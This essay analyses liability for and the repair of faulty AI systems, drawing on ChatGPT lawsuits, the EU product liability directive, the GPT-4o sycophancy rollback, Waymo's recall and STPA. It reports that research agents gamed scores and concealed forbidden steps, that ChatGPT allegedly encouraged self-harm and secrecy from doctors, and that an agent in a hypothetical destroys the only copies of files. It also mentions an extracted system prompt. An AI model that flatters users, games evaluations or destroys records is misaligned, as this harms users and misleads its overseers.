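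In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, which they allege ChatGPT encouraged. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design and for failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Unlike the negligence claims, the strict liability claims concern ChatGPT itself rather than how carefully OpenAI behaved. The Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

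They also argue that an alternative design was available. OpenAI uses a technology to block users who seek copyrighted material, and the complaint alleges that it chose not to use this for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, the alternative was already inside the product, like the marking service in the storage agent. This is useful evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that it would have done so at the right moments, because recognising a request for song lyrics is probably easier than recognising despair.

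OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes any harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". On the day of the lawsuit, it published a blog post about the safeguards it hoped to improve for people in distress. The post makes it hard to believe that this general kind of use was unforeseeable by then, although it doesn't prove what OpenAI foresaw when it designed the model.

*Raine* is now one of twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT that Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated on 3 February 2026 (*Order Re*). He paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it described the alleged defects as deliberate features: a persistent memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant availability. The plaintiffs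 claim that ChatGPT hurt people while working as OpenAI had designed it.

By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and both sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The company makes a similar argument in the Florida State cases, where it told a federal court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and in November Mathur-Ashton reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general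 filed their own lawsuits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

If OpenAI wins the argument about services, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless. For design defects, the difference may be smaller than it seems, because asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed is close to asking whether the designer acted reasonably. It would matter more for a manufacturing defect, where a company can be liable however careful it was.

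### A lawsuit about the rulebook

One of the newer cases involves a written specification. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for stopping it and urged her to keep this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that advice on medication deserved the same hard limit. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI, which called the case heartbreaking, said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

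If ChatGPT let Wan override the medical guidance because the rulebook allowed it, the case resembles the missing rule variant, and the fault is in the specification. If the rulebook forbade what ChatGPT wrote, the case is closer to the unlearned rule. The parents' argument about the hard limit depends on the first explanation, but the second might help them too, because they could argue that ChatGPT failed to meet OpenAI's published standard.

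The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI can write a firm rule, but not that a firm rule about medication would have worked, since a model might not learn every rule its developer writes. OpenAI could also argue that a strict ban would do harm. By the company's count, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and some of them presumably get useful help with their prescriptions. A court applying the alternative-design test would need to compare each design as a whole, including the good answers that a ban would block. A narrower rule, such as never helping someone to stop an epilepsy drug without a doctor, seems easier to defend.

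The defendants' other main argument is that these lawsuits are really about words. In *Garcia*, Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in it, and a California judge drew a similar line for social media on 9 June 2026. The judge let stand a jury verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child, because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child "regardless of any of the content". Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* notes that Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal and that courts may reach different conclusions about language models.

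The line between design and content is much harder to draw for a chatbot. Instagram's endless feed would be the same feature whatever the posts were about, but ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users consists of what it writes. On the other hand, OpenAI chose how to train the model that writes those answers, whereas Instagram's users write their own posts. A court could therefore treat a lasting tendency as part of the design and a single sentence as content. That division seems sensible, though it would not cover a person harmed by one highly unusual answer.

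The same design can also be defective for one harm and not for another. The families of Stein-Erik Soelberg and of the mother he killed are suing OpenAI separately, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the federal case could continue despite the one in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the model encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not rule on whether the model was defective.

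### The European directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, which avoids the American argument over whether it is one. Its preamble mentions AI systems and includes software that people use through the cloud. The directive has been in force since December 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

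A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The same test applies to manufacturing and design defects. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This legal rule closely resembles the main reply to Matthias.

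The word "entitled" matters because people might be entitled to better from a chatbot even if everyone knew it gave dangerous advice and nobody expected better. The expectation is also the public's, so a manufacturer can't lower it by writing a less demanding specification. The nearest thing to a specification defence is an exemption for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. It covers a company that leaves out a safeguard because the law forbids it, but not one that leaves it out because the customer's specification didn't mention it.

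A company that supplies a component is exempt from liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The programmer who built what the manager asked for has a roughly similar moral excuse but, unlike the supplier, can lose it by noticing the danger and keeping quiet.

A company that deploys a product can legally become its manufacturer by substantially modifying it outside the original manufacturer's control. It may be hard to tell when this has happened. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital system that decides which emergency patients are most urgent. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month while the hospital's own engineers make other changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians believe it has become a different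 one. Ferrario notes that liability to third parties depends on who is right.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume that the product was defective if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive doesn't define "malfunction". The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use, which could happen because one bottle is flawed or because every bottle in the line is too thin for fizzy drinks. The example therefore fits a broad sense of "malfunction" that includes design flaws. It doesn't settle whether a product malfunctions when it does its job but also causes harm.

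Two other presumptions may be more useful against AI companies. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A family suing over a trained model could therefore win without explaining how the weights produced the harmful behaviour. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

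Its best-known exemption is the *development-risk defence*. A manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of release or while the product was still under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes the most advanced knowledge, provided that it was accessible. The standard does not depend on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. Member states can exclude the defence for certain products. A developer could rely on the defence if no known method of testing would have revealed a model's fault, but not if it just hadn't thought of the test.

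The argument about content also arises under the directive. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes information. A chatbot maker could compare a bad answer to that column. The claimant would reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the answer, and the directive covers software. Her argument seems stronger, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes its advice for each reader.

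### The three variants in court

The company that lost its own contracts would get little help from either set of rules. The directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. In America, the company would mostly have to rely on its agreement with the developer. Under that agreement, "it met the specification" is a strong defence in the missing rule variant, because the specification probably defines what the developer promised.

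In a different hypothetical case, the company stores family photographs, and an agent it bought from a separate developer deletes a customer's only copies. The directive covers destroyed private data, though the customer could lose her claim if a free backup existed. Her compensation might be small, because old photographs are worth little to anyone else. In the American column of the table, the assumption is that the court treats the agent as a product and the photographs as property.

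| | American rules | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Failed part | A manufacturing defect only if the fault existed at the time of sale | Court probably presumes a defect, but the developer may escape if the fault arose later |
| Missing rule | Probably a design defect | Probably defective |
| Unlearned rule | Probably a design defect, possibly a manufacturing defect | Probably defective |

The customer's claim against the developer is weakest in the failed-part variant, even though everyone agrees that something malfunctioned. The marking service worked when the developer sold the agent and crashed later on one server. The customer should claim against the chip's maker if a memory chip failed, or against the storage company if an administrator overloaded the server. Under the directive, the disappearance of the photographs may count as an obvious malfunction, but the developer can then try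 to show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the agent. It can't use this defence if the crash came from software still under its control, such as an automatic update.

In the missing rule variant, the agent matches its intended design, so it has no manufacturing defect. The customer's lawyer would point to the agent with the marking service as a reasonable alternative design. The risk was foreseeable, since people often keep files without a second copy, and the extra cost of checking seems small beside the loss. Consumer expectations also favour her, because people pay a storage company to keep their files. In Europe the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because an afternoon with a test disk would have revealed it. It could still dispute the presumption by arguing that an agent that does what its specification requires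 has not malfunctioned, obviously or otherwise. But the customer sees an empty album in all three variants, so if "obvious" means obvious to her, it makes no difference whether the agent met its specification.

An agent that never learned a written rule is the hardest case to classify under American law. If the intended design includes the rule, every copy departs from it, and the customer could claim a manufacturing defect without proving that an alternative existed or that anyone was careless. She has to claim a design defect if the intended design is the reward, the data and the training process, because every copy matches those. California's *Barker* decision gives her some support for claiming a manufacturing defect, because it describes one as a difference either from the manufacturer's intended result or from other units of the same line, and the agent differs from the intended result.

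A court might reasonably resist this reading, because it would make developers strictly liable for every written rule their model failed to learn, while a developer that wrote no rules could insist that the customer prove a better design. Companies would then have an incentive to write vague rulebooks, or none. Treating the unlearned rule as a design defect avoids this, and the customer would probably still win, because the developers could have rewarded the model for sparing sole copies or put a barrier around it. Under the directive, a court would not have to choose between these readings, since the safety that people are entitled to expect from the agent is the same whether or not its developers wrote the rule down.

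## What has to be repaired when the design is at fault?

A court can sometimes award damages without deciding whether a product was badly made or badly designed, but an engineer has to know which to fix it, because the two faults need different repairs. If a part has failed, she compares the machine with its design and corrects whatever differs, as when an administrator restarts the crashed marking service.

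If the design is at fault, repairing a machine to match its design leaves the danger in place. A garage that replaced a Pinto's damaged fuel tank with a new one from Ford would have returned the car with the same weakness in a rear-end collision. The maker has to change the design and then replace or update every copy in use.

The opposite mistake is to change the design because one part failed. If the company retrained its model after the marking service crashed on one server, the service would still be down, and the retraining might introduce a fault into every copy of the model.

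### Matching the repair to the layer

The developer of a trained model has several repairs to choose from, and each changes a different layer of the system.

| Repair | What it changes | When it fits | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling back | Puts an earlier version's weights back into use | The latest training introduced the fault | Any fault the earlier version already had |
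| Adding a filter | Blocks certain outputs or actions | The harm is easy to recognise and urgent | The model's tendency to cause it by other routes |
| Changing the instructions | The text the model processes before a task | The deployer left something out | Tendencies that persist whatever the instructions |
| Retraining | The weights, through a new objective or new data | The developers rewarded the wrong thing or used unrepresentative data | Whatever the model still fails to learn |
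| Rewriting the specification | The written document | Nobody wrote the rule | Every fault below the document |

Suppose the agent in the missing rule variant is a trained model, and its developers respond to the loss by adding the rule to the specification. This corrects the document, but it only turns the missing rule variant into the unlearned rule variant. The reward, the weights and the instructions are the same as before, so every copy of the model will go on deleting records.

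Next they might add the rule to the agent's instructions, which takes a few minutes. This could work if the model follows instructions reliably and can find out which files have other copies. But its training on free space gave it no practice in leaving a disk too full when a rule requires it.

A filter that blocks the deletion of any file without another copy is more dependable. But the weights still favour free space, so the agent might empty the file instead, which frees the same space and gets past a filter that checks only for deletions. The filter can also have its own design flaw. If a contract has copies on two servers, the filters on both may check at the same moment, each find the other copy, and allow both deletions.

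Retraining the agent with a penalty for destroying the only copy of a file changes the weights, but the model may learn to spare the contracts folder rather than learn the general rule. Rolling back would not help, because no earlier version had the rule. The developers would probably do best to install the filter the same day and retrain later. They should still write the rule down, or somebody who finds the filter a nuisance may eventually remove it without knowing why it was there.

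### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

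OpenAI traced the problem to training. In the last stage, several reward signals score the model's responses on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

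Changing the weighting can reverse the result even if every signal scores answers as before. In this invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9.

| Share of the total score | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal 80%, user ratings 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Main signal 60%, user ratings 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

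With these numbers, flattery wins as soon as the user ratings count for more than a third.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it has an entire section on the subject. The case therefore resembles the variant in which a rule exists but the model hasn't learned it, so rewriting the spec would not have fixed the problem.

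OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the text the model processes before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly, but left the model's weights unchanged. On Monday it began replacing the weights with those of the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Rolling back the GPT-4o update made sense because the latest training had introduced the fault. The rollback must also have removed whatever was good about the update, and it couldn't guarantee a model free of sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company describes the restored version's answers only as more balanced.

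Some people looked for the cause in the system prompt. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure, so the two prompts could differ even if training was the whole cause.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts and to build more guardrails for honesty. The longer post from 2 May is mostly about how OpenAI approves updates. The company planned to add sycophancy tests, which it had lacked, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

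These changes are sensible because a rollback doesn't stop a company from training the same fault into its next model. But OpenAI doesn't say in the longer post whether it dropped the thumbs-up signal or gave it less weight, so outsiders know more about how OpenAI changed its reviews than about how it changed the training objective.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to repair a fault in its driving software. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia passed one. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

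Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It reported that 100 percent of them had the defect, so there would have been no point in inspecting them one by one.

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. According to the company, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The company says the features had not caused this behavior before the release.

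Waymo changed the priorities so that getting out of the way no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. Going back to the old prediction method would presumably also have stopped the behaviour, but changing the priorities seems the better repair, because the old ones would still have been dangerous whenever the cars made a bad prediction for another reason.

The first known event was on 22 September, and Waymo updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented, and asked whether Waymo had fixed the problem and planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December. It had already updated the cars and had no customers to notify because it owned them all, so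 the recall mainly put the defect and the repair on record.

Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, and its spokesperson told Blad that some came after the update (*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

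One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in preliminary findings, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a message to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. (Five other vehicles also passed the same bus.)

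The November update could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this. It changed what a car does when it calculates that it is blocking a bus, but this car drove on because a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. If the assistant was careless, the error is most like a failed part, and the repair is to retrain or replace that person. If most assistants would have given the same answer from the same pictures, the design of the assistance system is at fault. One could also blame the design for letting a single wrong answer send the car past a bus.

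Waymo may therefore have fixed the defect described in its recall filing without solving the problem that worried the schools. Signs of more than one cause had appeared even before the update was complete. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 police citations related to the behaviour in the recall, whereas Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. Not every incident leads to a citation, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference could mean that some violations had other causes.

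In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and the first known event, in September 2025, brought no citation either.

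Waymo first responded to a later fault by restricting its cars. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car failed to stop at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions and changed the maps its cars use, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Such restrictions can keep most cars out of floods, but they don't make a car stop when it reaches one.

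### Letting AI agents find the repair

A developer who knows that the fault is in the weights may still not know which training objective or data will remove it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals.

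For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, then saw its score and tried again. The agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed on three to five benchmarks. If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap.

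The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven repairs. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 57 per cent. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark no better than before. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

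The leading method reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations they did better than no treatment for almost every failure. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which is the same difficulty as with the contracts folder.

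For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The conditions favored the agents, because the humans had to submit a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human method both scored above zero and passed the check for general ability, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

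The agents used to repair reward hacking sometimes did it themselves. The researchers excluded 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs they monitored, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, imitated a benchmark in its training data or concealed a forbidden step.

The larger limit is that somebody must already know what is wrong and be able to measure it. In the unlearned rule variant, the developers could write several tests about sole copies and let agents search for a training method that passes them, but in the missing rule variant they would have had no such tests. The check for side effects is also narrow, because tests of arithmetic wouldn't show that a repair had made a model less sycophantic but needlessly contrary.

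### Was the old version always faulty?

Suppose the agent with the missing rule deletes a contract on Monday, and on Tuesday the company adds the rule to the specification. The program is the same on both days, but it met its specification on Monday and violates it on Tuesday. Floridi and colleagues say in a footnote that their faulty version of Word "will be deemed to malfunction" once developers discover the overlooked situation and amend the requirements. They don't discuss whether the program was already faulty before the amendment.

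The fault seems to have existed before the amendment. The company wrote the rule because it had lost a contract, and it would have had no reason to write one if nothing had been wrong on Monday. It would also be strange if adding a sentence to a document had made all the company's agents faulty.

Some amendments to a specification create a new standard. Suppose a company has always been glad for its AI agent to delete old server logs, and then a new law requires the company to keep them for five years. The company changes the specification, and the agent now violates it. But the agent wasn't faulty when it deleted logs the year before.

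Two judgements seem to be involved. The first is whether the agent conforms to the specification in force at the time, and in both examples the answer changes on Tuesday. The second is whether that specification was any good. Floridi and colleagues allow for the second judgement when they say that one can evaluate a specification by whether it fulfils its author's intention. On Monday, the specification already failed to express what the company wanted. Tuesday's amendment corrected the specification, but the agent still needed correcting.

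One can tell the two kinds of amendment apart by asking whether the people who approved the old specification would have accepted the new rule at the time. The managers would surely have agreed to protect their only copies, but they would have seen no point in keeping the logs. The test is less reliable when the rule is expensive, because the managers might have preferred to accept the risk. After losing the only copy of a contract, they may also be too confident that they would have agreed to the rule, so what they did at the time is better evidence than what they say now. If they were paying for backups of other important files, they probably cared about losing contracts too.

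OpenAI's new sycophancy tests mostly exposed an existing fault, since the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. But OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Agreeing too readily about holiday plans does little harm, but it can be dangerous when someone asks about stopping a medicine. The change in use meant that OpenAI also needed a stricter standard, even if the old one had once been good enough.

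The answer affects how far back a repair should go. If the amendment exposed an old fault, the company should update every copy, find out what its agents have already deleted, and try to recover it. In the server-log case, it only has to update the agents before the new law takes effect.

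## What can tests against a specification show about safety?

The company with the missing rule corrected its specification only after losing a contract. Only some kinds of test could have revealed the omission earlier. *Verification* checks whether a system matches its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification itself is right. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference, roughly, as "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

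Verification includes both running conformance tests and reading the code to check it against the specification. Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how companies develop car software, replaced the word "testing" with "verification" in version 4.0 to allow for reviews and inspections, according to the consultancy Omnex (2026).

Suppose a tester runs the agent in the missing rule variant on a disk that is 85 per cent full and holds a contract that exists nowhere else. The agent brings the disk down to 78 per cent and deletes the contract. She has to score the run against the specification, which requires only that the disk be below 80 per cent, so the agent passes. More test disks wouldn't help, because she would score them all against the same specification.

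If she notices the contract in the list of deleted files and asks whether the company wanted to keep it, she has begun to validate the specification. A good way to do this deliberately is to run the agent on copies of the company's real disks and show the managers what it deleted. They might see nothing wrong in the specification but recognise the name of a major customer in the list. They could still miss a file that only the legal department cares about.

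### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that her profession often confuses reliability with safety. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A machine that keeps breaking down is unreliable, but it is still safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

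Sometimes increasing either reliability or safety means reducing the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but each burst does more damage because the pressure is higher by then. A storage agent that stops whenever it can't tell whether a file has another copy will lose fewer records but leave more disks too full.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend on its engines and switch them off once sensors in its legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced brief false signals. Engineers expected this noise, and it didn't mean the legs were faulty. But the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. In Leveson's view, the legs and the software both met their requirements, so neither failed. She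 calls this a *component interaction accident*.

The early shutdown is only the most probable cause of the loss, because the lander never made radio contact after its descent. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the loss, also considered other possibilities, such as the parachute coming down on top of the lander.

Accounts of the software also differ. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) says that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that brief false signals would do no harm, which supports Leveson. But SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* includes the statement that the software was "not properly implemented", which sounds as if the requirements were fine and the programmers made a mistake. Both accounts can be true if the engineers intended the software to ignore such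 signals but nobody wrote that down clearly, in which case it would resemble the missing rule. NASA's account seems the better evidence because it describes what the documents required, whereas "not properly" could mean contrary to the documents or contrary to what somebody intended.

A full rehearsal could have exposed the problem without any written requirement, because engines stopping in mid-air would obviously be a failure. The engineers ran a system test, but the assessment team found that the sensors were miswired at the time, so the false signals didn't appear. The engineers didn't repeat the test with the correct wiring.

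Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A system that reliably met its requirements would be safe if they included everything that safety demands, but a tester can't tell from reliability figures whether the requirements are complete.

### Two definitions of failure

The philosopher Luca Del Frate distinguishes function-based definitions of engineering failure, under which an artifact fails when it can't do what it is for, from specification-based ones, under which it fails when it departs from its specification.

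Leveson's book defines failure as not performing an intended function, but then defines the intended function by the component's requirements. By that definition the lander's software didn't fail, although it failed badly if its intended function was to land the spacecraft.

The agent with the missing rule meets neither definition if its function is only to free disk space. A company that records only failures would therefore record nothing on the day it lost the contract.

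*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that software doesn't fail unless the hardware does, and that it causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. Floridi and colleagues hold a similar view, and the compiler bug that affected Claude counts against both views. Leveson's more modest claim, that most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements, is easier to believe. But the studies she cites for it are from 1992 and 2012, and in trained models, errors can also arise between the requirements and the weights.

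### Starting from the loss

Many older methods of hazard analysis start with the parts of a machine and ask what happens if each one breaks. Such a method would find the failed part variant of the storage agent and miss the missing rule. Leveson's method, called STPA, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
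2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step has four standard questions. For the storage agent, the main command is to delete a file, and the main losses are records the company needs and work that stops because a disk is full.

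| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The disk fills up and nobody can save new records |
| The agent gives it | The file has no other copy |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the original before the backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps deleting after the disk has dropped below 80 per cent |

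Thomas uses a template to turn each answer into a requirement, and the second row becomes "The agent shall not delete a file when no other copy exists." This is the missing rule, and finding it didn't require imagining a broken part.

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons the agent would give such a command. The drawing from the second step shows that the agent receives the files' dates and how full the disk is, but no information about copies. So besides the rule, the agent needs a way to find out which files it applies to. Thomas's 2024 *STPA Introduction* applies the same step to a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is still in the air. The software works as designed, but its record of the spacecraft's state is wrong.

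The first two rows of the table conflict when every file on a disk is the only copy. Leveson's book gives a similar example of train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. In a list of prohibitions, this conflict would go unnoticed until it arose in use.

STPA finds the missing rule only if somebody lists the loss of records in the first step. Listing that loss is easier than thinking of the rule, because most managers could say what they would hate to lose without knowing how an agent might lose it. But they could still overlook a loss, such as a breach of customers' privacy, and then the analysis wouldn't cover whether the agent should have deleted some files sooner.

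There is some evidence that STPA works better than HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations such as a pipe with no flow. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team using HAZOP came up with 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same system. The researchers concluded that both methods gave useful results but that the HAZOP team hadn't considered some matters adequately. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who developed STPA, is not a neutral source. She also says that there are very few scientific comparisons.

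### Two standards for the same car

The car industry has two standards for these hazards, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function is insufficient. If a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has broken, the hazard falls under ISO 26262. If everything works but the car can't recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in fog, it falls under ISO 21448.

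An incomplete specification can cause harm even on an ordinary road in good weather. The certification company UL Solutions (2024) therefore describes ISO 21448 too narrowly when it says the standard addresses hazards that arise when a system operates outside its intended conditions.

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to the design intent, so it covers programming errors present in every car as well as broken parts. It leaves out cases where the intent itself was inadequate, which ISO 21448 covers. If the standards applied to storage software, the failed part would come under ISO 26262 and the missing rule under ISO 21448. The unlearned rule could come under ISO 26262, because the agent departs from what its developers intended, or under ISO 21448, because the trained model arguably isn't good enough at its job.

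A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), avoids this choice by covering both "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour" of AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes the quality and completeness of data, which matters for models like the one that learned to spare only the contracts folder.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. The software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, is at the stage where ISO's members comment on a draft, and ISO lists part 7 as a working draft. UL Solutions expected the new edition in 2027, with more guidance on machine learning and training data. Omnex now expects it in the second quarter of 2028.

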